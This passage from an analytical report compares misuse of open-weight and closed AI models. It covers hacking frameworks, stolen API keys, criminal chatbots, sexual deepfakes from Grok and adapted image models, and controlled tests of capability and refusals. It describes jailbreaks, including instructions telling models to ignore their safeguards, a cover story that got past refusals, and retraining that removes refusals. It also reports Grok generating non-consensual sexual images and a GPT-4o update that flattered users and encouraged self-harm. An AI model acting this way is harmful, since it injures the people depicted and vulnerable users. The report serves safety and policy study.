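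That is about 160 new control pages a day after the withdrawal, compared with about 12 a day before it, even counting only from 1 August. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because Lake counted at one moment and the longer count added up everything that had appeared over months. Researchers and authorised testers also ran ARTEX, and the publicity probably brought in many of them. Still, the growth shows that withdrawing a free tool achieves little once it has become popular.

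### Stolen and resold access

Stolen keys are relevant to the openness question because they let outsiders use a closed model without its provider's consent. The provider sees what looks like a normal paying customer, who may learn of the theft only from the bill.

Thieves look for such keys systematically. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy servers holding fake Amazon cloud credentials that raised an alarm when anyone used them. Over six days, one operator using six rented machines stole 53 of the credentials and tried each on Amazon's service for hosted AI models within ten seconds of stealing it. The operator called the cheapest model on offer, which suggests they were checking that the keys worked before using or selling them. The operator also searched for files in which programmers keep keys for OpenAI and Anthropic.

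In November 2026 Amazon reported that China-linked groups had used ARTEX to steal API keys, then used those keys to run the AI models that drove the next thefts. Baba Aissa's *Pirater pour survivre* (2026) says the groups' agents inadvertently described their attacks to Amazon. *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*, by Application Security Standards, notes that the evidence came from Amazon's decoy servers. The evidence therefore shows what the attackers tried, but not how many real companies lost keys. The operation could sustain itself as long as each key provided enough computing to find at least one more.

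Microsoft documented the resale business in a lawsuit it filed in December 2024. It had discovered that July that a group was using keys stolen from its customers to reach OpenAI models on its cloud service. Microsoft also seized a website that the group depended on. Some members built software to get round the safeguards, others adapted it and sold access, and the buyers mostly produced forbidden images. Only the people who built the software needed much skill.

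Google has noticed the same shift. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) summarises a September 2026 report in which Google listed theft of paid AI services and cloud computing among attackers' current aims. The AI labs' customers have thus become a source of access to closed models, much as owners of attacked phones became a source of exploits.

### Criminal chatbots

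Criminals also sell chatbots to each other, usually claiming to have built a model without any restrictions. Investigators who examined several of these chatbots found that they ran on existing models.

| Chatbot | Who examined it | Underlying model |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (2023) | SlashNext | GPT-J, open-weight |
| A WormGPT successor (2025) | Cato Networks | Grok, through its hosted service |
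| Another WormGPT successor (2025) | Cato Networks | Mixtral, open-weight |
| Xanthorox (2026) | Google | Several commercial products, including Gemini |

SlashNext reported in 2023 that the seller of the original WormGPT claimed to have started from GPT-J, a free model from the research group EleutherAI, and trained it on data about malware. The seller shut WormGPT down within weeks of the publicity, and others reused the name. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks got two later versions, sold through the messaging app Telegram, to reveal their hidden instructions. One passed customers' questions to Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The other appeared to run Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. In both cases the seller had mainly added instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards.

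Xanthorox was advertised as a private model that ran on the seller's own servers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) found that Xanthorox relied on other companies' AI products, including Google's. Google disabled the accounts and projects it could identify.

Two of these four chatbots used open-weight models and two used closed ones. The sample is far too small to estimate how often sellers use each kind, but it shows that criminal chatbots do not need open weights. A seller who uses a closed model depends on the provider not noticing, whereas a seller with a copy of Mixtral can keep using it after any investigation. Customers pay for convenience and for the promise that no one is monitoring them, which was false for the chatbots that used Grok or Gemini.

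### What the record leaves out

Closed models will dominate the published cases whatever their true share of misuse, because only their providers have logs to search. OpenAI alone reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and said that attackers mostly used its models to speed up methods they already had.

Suppose that attackers run 100 campaigns with closed models and 100 with open ones. Providers discover and publish 10 of the closed-model campaigns, and investigators identify the model in 2 of the open-model ones. Closed models then account for five-sixths of the published cases, although attackers used both kinds equally. If attackers had run 500 campaigns with open models, at the same detection rates, there would be 10 published cases of each kind. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so we cannot infer from the number of published Claude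 cases whether attackers use Claude more than any other model.

The record is also incomplete for closed models, because companies choose what to publish. Reporting a campaign they stopped makes them look vigilant, and the campaigns they missed never appear. Providers that publish no such reports seem to have had no misuse.

Investigators can sometimes identify an open model without a provider's help. PROMPTSTEAL's code contained Qwen's name because the malware had to specify a model to Hugging Face. Attackers also leave evidence by mistake. The group that broke into firewalls left its working files on a publicly readable server, and McCarthy and Ramati reconstructed one attack from both sides using its operator's leaked logs. The FBI's statement about DeepSeek was based on attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX, whose settings record the model.

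Network records are much less informative. Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* traces an intrusion with another AI framework over 16 days, in which the attacker once made 56 requests to Amazon's cloud in 141 milliseconds. That is too fast for someone typing, so a program must have sent them. But an ordinary script could be as fast, and the log does not show which model, if any, chose the requests.

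A record can also name the right model and still be wrong about misuse. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced PromptLock, which it believed was the first AI-driven ransomware. PromptLock was a research prototype from New York University that a team member had uploaded to a malware-scanning site, and no criminal had used it against anyone. It had looked like the case that critics of open weights had predicted because it relied on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that runs on a personal computer.

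Evidence from captured attacker servers is the best available for comparing models, because it shows what attackers chose when they could use either open or closed models. It has its own bias towards careless attackers and users of one program. An espionage service with its own computers would appear in neither the FBI's sample nor any provider's logs. Even so, the two sources give opposite impressions, since the providers' reports describe many uses of closed models, while the ARTEX servers mostly ran models whose makers publish weights.

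### What closure achieved

Anthropic's control over its closed model let it end the extortion campaign and the Chinese espionage campaign by closing accounts, and its record of the attackers' targets let it warn victims. Attackers running the same operation on a private copy of a model would have kept their access and stayed hidden. In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI, and said that finding it may have prevented a planned mass attack.

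But the controls took effect late. The extortionist who used Anthropic's model had already reached 17 organisations, and the Chinese group had attacked about 30 before Anthropic understood the campaign, though it broke into only a few. Both had got past the model's refusals, the Chinese group with a simple cover story. Microsoft filed its suit about five months after discovering the stolen keys. Providers detect misuse from patterns across many requests, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued in the case of phishing, and those patterns appear only after the misuse has begun.

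Losing an account also does not end an attacker's access to AI. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft closed accounts belonging to five state-linked groups, including the one now known for PROMPTSTEAL. By mid-2025 that group was using Qwen through Hugging Face. There is no evidence that the ban caused the change, but it did not stop the group from finding a model. OpenAI also found Chinese-speaking users asking ChatGPT how to automate more of their phishing with DeepSeek. OpenAI could close their ChatGPT accounts but could not see what they then did elsewhere.

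ARTEX users' preference for DeepSeek gives some indication of how much the safeguards of closed models prevent. If Claude and GPT had complied as readily, attackers would have had less reason to choose a model for its lack of guardrails. Refusals therefore probably drove some attackers to DeepSeek, which was cheaper and good enough. The refusals prevented whatever those attackers could have done with the best closed model but did not do with DeepSeek. That difference appears small for break-ins through old flaws and weak passwords, but it could be much larger for attacks that need new exploits, for which the strongest models matter more.

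Hosting companies can also block attackers, an option that is hardly mentioned in the record. Many attackers who use open-weight models depend on servers run by DeepSeek, Hugging Face or a reseller, and these companies can refuse service just as Anthropic can. A hosting company that watched for ARTEX's recognisable behaviour could cut off the cheapest access to an open model without anyone recalling its weights. Determined attackers could rent computers and run the model themselves, but they would have to pay more and know more than the novices the FBI is worried about.

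## Records of AI models used to make sexual images of real people and children

Critics blamed open-weight models for fake sexual images long before anyone used such models to break into computer systems. In its assessment of marginal risk, Stanford HAI singled out these images as a harm that open models made considerably worse. Around New Year 2026, a closed model produced large numbers of them on a social network. The two records allow a comparison of open and closed models within one kind of harm.

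### Adapted models that anyone can download

A user who has downloaded an image model such as Stable Diffusion can train it further on pictures of one person. This produces a small add-on file that makes the model draw that person, and other people can copy the file. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) covers Hugging Face and Civitai, two large sites for sharing these adapted models. It found almost 35,000 that were meant to depict identifiable people, the great majority on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022.

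The researchers examined 2,000 of the models in detail, and 96% depicted women. The subjects ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. A person with a consumer computer can make such a model quickly. More of these models appeared after August 2024, when the German company Black Forest Labs released Flux, a new open model.

Not every model of a real person is meant for sexual images. Civitai forbids explicit pictures of identifiable people, so Hawkins and colleagues looked for signs of sexual intent in the tags and descriptions that uploaders had written, and found them on many of the models. They generated no images. The download total shows how often people copied the files, but one download could lead to thousands of images or none. It also misses models that people share in private groups.

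### Nudify services

Many people who want a fake nude upload a photograph to a "nudify" website or app, which returns an altered version, rather than running an AI model themselves. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites earlier studies of 20 such websites and 29 apps, which found that many of the sites targeted women and that the apps' design and marketing encouraged abuse. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation estimated that the ten leading sites drew more than 38 million visits in October 2026, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026).

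The operators of these sites have good reason to use open-weight models, because most closed models have filters that make such images harder to produce. But the visit figures do not show which models the sites run. If most sites do use open weights, openness matters mainly to the few people who build the sites. Their customers depend on a hosted service, which a court, a payment company or an app store can cut off.

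### What the Internet Watch Foundation has counted

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity whose analysts find child sexual abuse material online and have it removed. Its analysts first saw AI-generated material in the spring of 2023. The table combines several IWF publications.

| Period | Reports containing realistic AI material | Images and videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 193 | About 7,000, of which 13 were videos |
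| 2025 | 491 | 8,029, of which 3,443 were videos |
| January to June 2026 | Not published | More AI images than in all of 2025 |

The numbers of reports come from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The 2024 total is calculated from the 14% rise given in the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

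The charity's most quoted figure is a 26,385% rise in AI videos, from only 13 to about 3,440. The Japan Times gives 1,286 videos for the first half of 2025, which leaves about 2,150 for the second half. Growth was therefore still fast after the initial jump, though far below the headline rate. The number of still images seems to have fallen by about a third in 2025, from roughly 7,000 to 4,586. Offenders did not necessarily make fewer images, since the count depends on what the public reports and where analysts look.

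Offenders could already download image models in 2022, but realistic videos were rare until 2025. They probably became more common because the tools had become much better at making video, so capability explains the increase in videos better than release mode does.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that AI images were about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the charity acted on in 2025. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI images. Of the AI videos, 65% fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

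Analysts used to recognise AI images by their polished look, but by 2025 many looked like ordinary amateur photographs. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that experts can sometimes identify an image as synthetic only because they know the child and know that the event never happened. An image file occasionally records the model, software and add-ons used to make it, but offenders can remove this information. Analysts therefore cannot divide the yearly totals between open and closed models.

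The charity has more direct evidence about adapted models. On one forum its analysts examined in December 2025, users could choose from 202 of them, including some that reproduced the likenesses of known abuse victims. The files are small and work offline, so copies can remain in use after one site removes them. Analysts also found subscription services that let customers generate material from ready-made models of children. Like users of nudify sites, these customers didn't need to download or train anything.

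Report Remove, a service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline, also receives reports from children who believe somebody has faked images of them. It received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of these fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software.

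### Grok on X

In December 2025 xAI added image editing to Grok, its closed model, which has a public account on the social network X. Users could reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and the altered picture appeared in the same public thread. From late December, users asked Grok to undress women and children in photos or pose them sexually.

Demand for Grok's images surged on 31 December, after Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives two estimates of how many were sexual.

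The New York Times ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to pick out pictures of women and the other to judge whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of the images, or at least 1.8 million, were sexual images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexual, which implies about three million over 11 days. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000.

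The estimate for children rests on only 101 cases, so the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone, and errors in judging age could widen that range. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on 5 January, covered more than 20,000 images from earlier in the episode. Software classified 2% of them as showing people aged 18 or younger, and a manual check of those found 30 young women or girls in minimal clothing. Those 30 were about 0.15% of all the images, compared with 0.5% in the later sample. The gap may come from the different dates or definitions.

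The totals also depend on what counts as sexual. The campaign group included pictures of people in swimwear, so some of its three million images were much milder than fake nudes. Some users may have asked for pictures of themselves. But neither estimate includes images that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

### What the restrictions achieved

On 8 January X limited image generation by the Grok account to users who paid for premium features, and the number of images fell significantly. The following week X said that nobody could ask the account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis" anymore. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then produced few bikini pictures but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not cover the app or the website.

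Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public Grok conversations from 19 February to 27 March 2026 and examined the 50,041 in which Grok had made an image that they could still retrieve. The open-weight model Qwen3.5 flagged suspicious cases, and a person reviewed each one. In 1,526 conversations (3.05%), a user had asked for a sexual image of a real person and Grok had made it. The share falls to 2.94% without the 57 requests in which users appeared to be asking for pictures of themselves.

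The 3% figure is not directly comparable with the January estimates of 41% and 65%, which counted any sexual image. Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests concerning real people that Grok fulfilled. Their study does show that abuse continued steadily after the restrictions. About 81% of the people depicted appeared to be women, and the researchers classed nearly a quarter of the targets as private individuals. That last share is uncertain because their software assigned people's public roles correctly only 52% of the time.

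The 1,526 cases came from 839 accounts, and the nine most active accounts produced a fifth of them, roughly 34 images each in the sample alone. X could have suspended those nine accounts, but suspension can't stop people who run an adapted model at home.

xAI had the means to intervene earlier but had assigned few people to the work. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of users, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. X had also filed three annual risk reports under that EU law without mentioning Grok. In June 2026 sexualised deepfakes of famous women were still available on Grok, as IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported.

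### Comparing the two

| | Adapted open models | Grok on X |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Almost 15 million downloads in two to two and a half years | 1.8 to 3 million sexual images in 9 to 11 days |
| People depicted | Mostly women, many of them famous, and some children | Mostly women, including private individuals, and some children |
| Skill required | Some, unless the user goes to a nudify service | Typing a request |
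| Reach | Private until the user shares the image | Public at once, on a large social network |
| Stopping production | Sites can delete files, but copies keep working | The provider cut the volume within days |

Neither record says how many people were victims. Several adapted models may depict the same celebrity, and several Grok images the same woman.

Grok's burst of sexual images was far larger than anything comparable that researchers could see. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the biggest forums for fake sexual videos, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. But a rough calculation suggests that private production with open models may be as large. Grok posted about 200,000 sexual images a day at its peak, while downloads of adapted open models averaged 16,000 to 19,000 a day. If each download led to about a dozen sexual images over its lifetime, the open models would have matched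 Grok's peak rate for two years, compared with Grok's nine days. The real average per download is unknown and could be a hundred or almost none.

In the hacking cases, closed models were overrepresented because their providers searched their logs. For sexual images, outsiders could count Grok's output because Grok published it. This also overrepresents closed models, since an image that someone makes at home and keeps leaves no public trace.

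Openness explains some features of the harm that are absent with Grok. People can adapt an open model to depict a chosen person, use it where no provider can see, and keep the adapted model after every website has deleted it. This matters most for the abuse of children, because offenders can keep generating new images of a real victim years after police have stopped the original abuse.

The access channel best explains how quickly and widely people misused Grok. According to TechSpot, Grok's app had offered a "Spicy Mode" for adult content since August 2025, months before the surge. From December, anyone on X could also edit a stranger's photograph for free, where the stranger and everyone else could see the result. Fontana and colleagues point out that an abuser previously had to find a tool, obtain a picture, make the image and publish it. On X, a single request did all four. The fourteenfold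 increase followed one post by Musk, with no change in release mode.

Publication also added to the harm. A woman may never find out about a fake image that a colleague makes and keeps, but women on X saw fake images of themselves in replies to their own posts. One wrote, "I didn't give you my permission." Blocking further requests did not remove the images already posted. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 test on X in which complaints about non-consensual sexual images led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints led to quick removals.

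The provider's choice of safeguards is a separate cause. Grok is a closed model, but Hawkins and colleagues note that output filters generally make it harder to create non-consensual images with closed models. xAI could have had such filters in December, since it introduced some in January. The fall in images after 8 January cannot all be credited to the restrictions, because the public outcry may have put off some users and others may have lost interest. Some may also have moved to nudify sites, but the 38 million visits in October cannot show whether they did without a comparable figure from before January.

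### Laws on images, services and models

Governments have aimed laws at three different points.

| What the law acts on | Examples | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Images and the people who share them | US Take It Down Act of 2025 | In force |
| Services that host or spread images | UK Online Safety Act, EU Digital Services Act | Investigations of X still open |
| AI systems and models | EU ban on nudification tools, UK offence covering generators of child abuse images | EU ban in force since 2 December |

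The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. A 2026 study by Cuevas and Ribeiro, cited by Fontana and colleagues, found that new US regulation had not suppressed activity on three forums used to create such images. A law against publishing may have more effect on a large platform with staff and assets in the United States than on a forum with anonymous members.

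Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January 2026 and can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Three days later it welcomed the changes to Grok but kept the case open (Ofcom, 2026). In October it narrowed the case to illegal content, partly because X had fixed a separate problem with its age checks, but it had still made no finding (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The European Commission's investigation, which began in early 2026, was also unresolved in December. X changed Grok within two weeks of the surge, when the investigations had barely started, if at all, so the threat of action may have influenced the company more than any penalty has.

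Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that the British law treats an AI image shared on a social network like any other post, but does not cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot itself, it does not search multiple websites and it cannot generate pornography. Ofcom has said that this limits what it can do about standalone chatbots, yet X's restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website.

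The EU ban, which became law in July 2026 as an amendment to the AI Act, is the broadest attempt to regulate the tools themselves. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), it covers systems built to create non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent this. Companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and national authorities can withdraw products from the market. A company can therefore break the law by selling a general-purpose tool like Grok with weak safeguards, even if nobody designed it for abuse.

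On the first day of the ban, nine of the ten leading nudify sites were still online in the EU. The tenth, which was subject to Estonian law, appeared to have closed. The Commission had targeted the routes by which customers find the sites, asking Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping such tools from spreading. One day is too short to judge a ban. The ten sites received more than six million visits from the EU in October, and repeating that count in a few months would show whether enforcement has worked.

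A ban on selling unsafe systems suits hosted services better than model weights that people already have and can strip of safeguards. The British offence goes further and covers people who make, adapt, possess or supply a model designed to generate child abuse images. In March 2026 it was in the final stages of passing through Parliament, and US federal law had no equivalent. A recent American court ruling suggested that the constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated abuse images. A possession offence can apply to someone whose private copy no website can delete, but police still have to find that person, and they have little evidence to work from if the model is stored offline.

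## Controlled tests of open and closed AI models

Researchers can't use records of misuse to separate a model's contribution from its users' choices. The FBI's evidence on ARTEX, for example, doesn't show how much price, ability and missing safeguards each influenced attackers' preference for DeepSeek's models. In a controlled test, researchers give several models the same task under the same conditions, so differences in the results come mostly from the models.

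### Making an open model as dangerous as possible

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can retrain a model to comply. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train gpt-oss further but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

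The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it further in biology and in hacking. They mainly compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model. In biology, they also tested open-weight models from three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba). The biology tests used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to approximate what people could get from o3 after evading its safeguards.

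| Test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point ahead on one, behind on three | Generally the strongest |
| Four biology tests from SecureBio, a non-profit | About equal | 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
| Hacking puzzles | Behind | Not compared |
| Five small simulated networks | Neither broke in without hints | Not compared |

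Most of the model's improvement in biology came from no longer refusing and from using the web. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.

The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. Scores on the hardest puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but on a live network so many failures would probably attract attention.

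OpenAI's framework calls a model's capability "High" if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, for example by meaningfully helping novices create a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach that level in biology, chemistry or hacking even after this training. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Both findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

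The comparison could have overstated or understated the marginal risk of gpt-oss. The researchers retrained gpt-oss but not the rival open models, so its advantage over them, and therefore its marginal risk, looked larger than if they had retrained them all. But they used small training sets and gave gpt-oss simple tools, so another team might get better results from it. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although SecureBio helped with the biology tests.

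Wallace and colleagues raised the problem of the shifting baseline themselves, and advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

### What later models changed

The hacking results went out of date within a year. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the company published the weights. Their main exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts.

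Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for Z.AI's GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, and step 28.5 for the best American closed models. If one of Kimi K3's ten attempts reached step 32, the other nine averaged about step 15. An attacker who can easily try again cares more about the best attempt than the average one.

Closed models were further ahead at writing exploits. In a test of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, the best closed models turned an average of 20 into exploits that let them run their own code, while Kimi K3 did so with none.

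Z.AI released GLM-5.3 the following month. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete exploits without human help, which Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do, in April. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and has an interest in portraying open models as dangerous. Irregular, a security research firm, also tested GLM-5.3, and the model completed 3 of its 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the firm's best result for an open model, though the leading closed models did better.

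Releasing gpt-oss still looks reasonable, because it adds little to what hackers can do now that stronger open-weight models are available. But developers can no longer assume, as they could in 2025, that a new open-weight model can't attack a network by itself.

### How far open models lag behind

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. For hacking, AISI measures the lag by running open and closed models on the same tasks, pairing each open model with an earlier closed model that has a similar score, and counting the months between their release dates.

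| Source and date | Open-weight model | Kind of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Models released from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, December 2025 | Leading open models | General ability, using outside data | 4 to 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Just under 7 months |
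| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Separate hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Combined hacking score | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers the four July results and concludes that open-weight models' lag in hacking has narrowed from 6 to 10 months to between 4 and 7 months. The separate tasks are the firmer evidence, since each model had five attempts at each of 70 tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. AISI had fewer simulated networks and considers their results weaker. The 4 to 7 month range also leaves out DeepSeek V4-Pro's simulated-network result, which was worse than that of a closed model released seven months earlier that was not itself the best at hacking.

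The December 2025 estimate, from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, uses two outside measures of general ability, so it doesn't belong to the same series. Open models lagged by four months on a collection of standard benchmarks and by at most eight months on the length of task a model can complete. AISI suggests that the lags may differ because developers tune open models for well-known benchmarks, or because open models struggle more with long tasks. The July results fit the second explanation, because both open models lagged further behind on the long network attack than on the short tasks.

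The latest figure comes from the research group Epoch AI, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The groups measuring the lag use different tests and may count it differently, so this figure doesn't necessarily mean the lag has stopped narrowing. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described the lag in *The Epoch Brief* as the distance between GLM-5.3 and the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". GLM-5.3 came out in August, so if Epoch counted back from October, the lag between release dates, which AISI measures, would be about two months shorter.

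A lag in months also doesn't show how much stronger the closed models are. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) described its hardest simulated network so far, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. The two models in the title, both closed models from OpenAI, broke into it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. When a new generation of models can do something the previous one never managed, a model a few months behind may be unable to do it at all. AISI had already warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match the large jump that closed models made in April.

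The lag gives defenders time to use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar models without safeguards. AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer".

Price may matter to attackers as much as a few months' difference in ability. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other companies, so actual costs may differ.

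### Which models refuse

Tests of hacking ability usually switch off the closed models' safeguards or use tasks that the models don't refuse. Other tests measure whether models will help with harmful requests. In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, published a pilot test of 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The organisation asked each model for help with terrorism and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Each request came in three versions, in which the user stated a harmful purpose, gave no purpose or claimed to be a researcher.

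About a third of the answers gave real help beyond an ordinary web search. The models refused completely in 57% of cases, and in another 15% they warned the user but still supplied the content. They complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42% of those that mentioned research, although the technical content was the same. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those about topics such as planning and avoiding detection.

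Openness did not explain which models refused. The two safest were Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, with the Chinese company MiniMax close behind. The developer's choices seem to have mattered more than whether the model was open or closed, as they did with Grok's image filters.

The clearest result about open weights comes from Tech Against Terrorism's tests of two models whose safeguards other people had removed. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The tests compared each model with its standard version, which isolates the effect of removing the safeguards better than comparing different companies' models does. Nobody can modify a closed model this way without first obtaining its weights.

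The pilot was a deliberately easy test. Each exchange was one question and one answer, with no attempt to persuade a model that had refused, so its organisers treat the rate of harmful help as a lower bound. The pilot covered only text and only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on their list. It tested four closed models, too few to represent closed models in general. With about 90 answers per model, chance could move a model's compliance rate by about ten percentage points either way, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

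Tests in other fields found larger differences between particular models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible harmful uses, and that the model refused none. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test. The comparison covers only one open and one closed model, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from openness and how much from the priorities of Z.AI and Anthropic.

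### Whether safeguards last

Anyone with a model's weights can permanently remove its safeguards, whereas the provider of a closed model can fix a weakness for all users after someone exploits it.

AISI's experts found a way past the safeguards of every system they had tested by late 2025, but the effort required varied widely. For two leading models released six months apart, getting harmful biological information took an expert ten minutes with the earlier model and more than seven hours with the later one. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. The safeguards on open-weight models took very little time to bypass, but so did those on some closed models whose developers had invested little in protection. More capable models were not noticeably harder to bypass.

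Closed models released since then are not secure either. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, found hundreds of methods that worked across many kinds of harmful request on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts using simple methods, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The Claude result comes from a company testing its own product, and resisting simple methods is easier than resisting AISI's experts. The GLM-5.3 result matters mostly for people who use the model through a hosted service, since anyone running their own copy can remove the safeguards entirely.

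*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI couldn't have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because people were downloading it from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

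The same paper lists 16 unsolved technical problems, in five areas:

- choosing training data so that a model never learns harmful skills
- training a model so that it resists later tampering
- testing what a model can do after someone has tampered with it
- releasing a model in stages before publishing the weights
- tracing where copies go and what people use them for

Casper and colleagues think that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal difficult. Filtering training data looks like the most promising place to start because a model that never learned something has no hidden knowledge to recover. Some experiments that filtered out biological material greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology. But when OpenAI roughly halved the amount of certain biological data in gpt-oss's training, the model still did as well in biology as a closed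 OpenAI model of similar general ability that had not had the same cut.

Casper and colleagues suggest that the details of the filtering matter. Outsiders cannot compare the experiments because developers publish too little about how much they removed. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for a habit such as refusing harmful requests. It may be harder for hacking, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and it is unclear whether developers could remove one skill and keep the other.

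### What people achieve with a model

A model can score well on a test without being much help to the people who would misuse it. Uplift studies measure this help by giving some people a model and others only the internet, then comparing their results. The early studies by OpenAI and RAND tested much weaker models than today's, so they are now mainly of historical interest.
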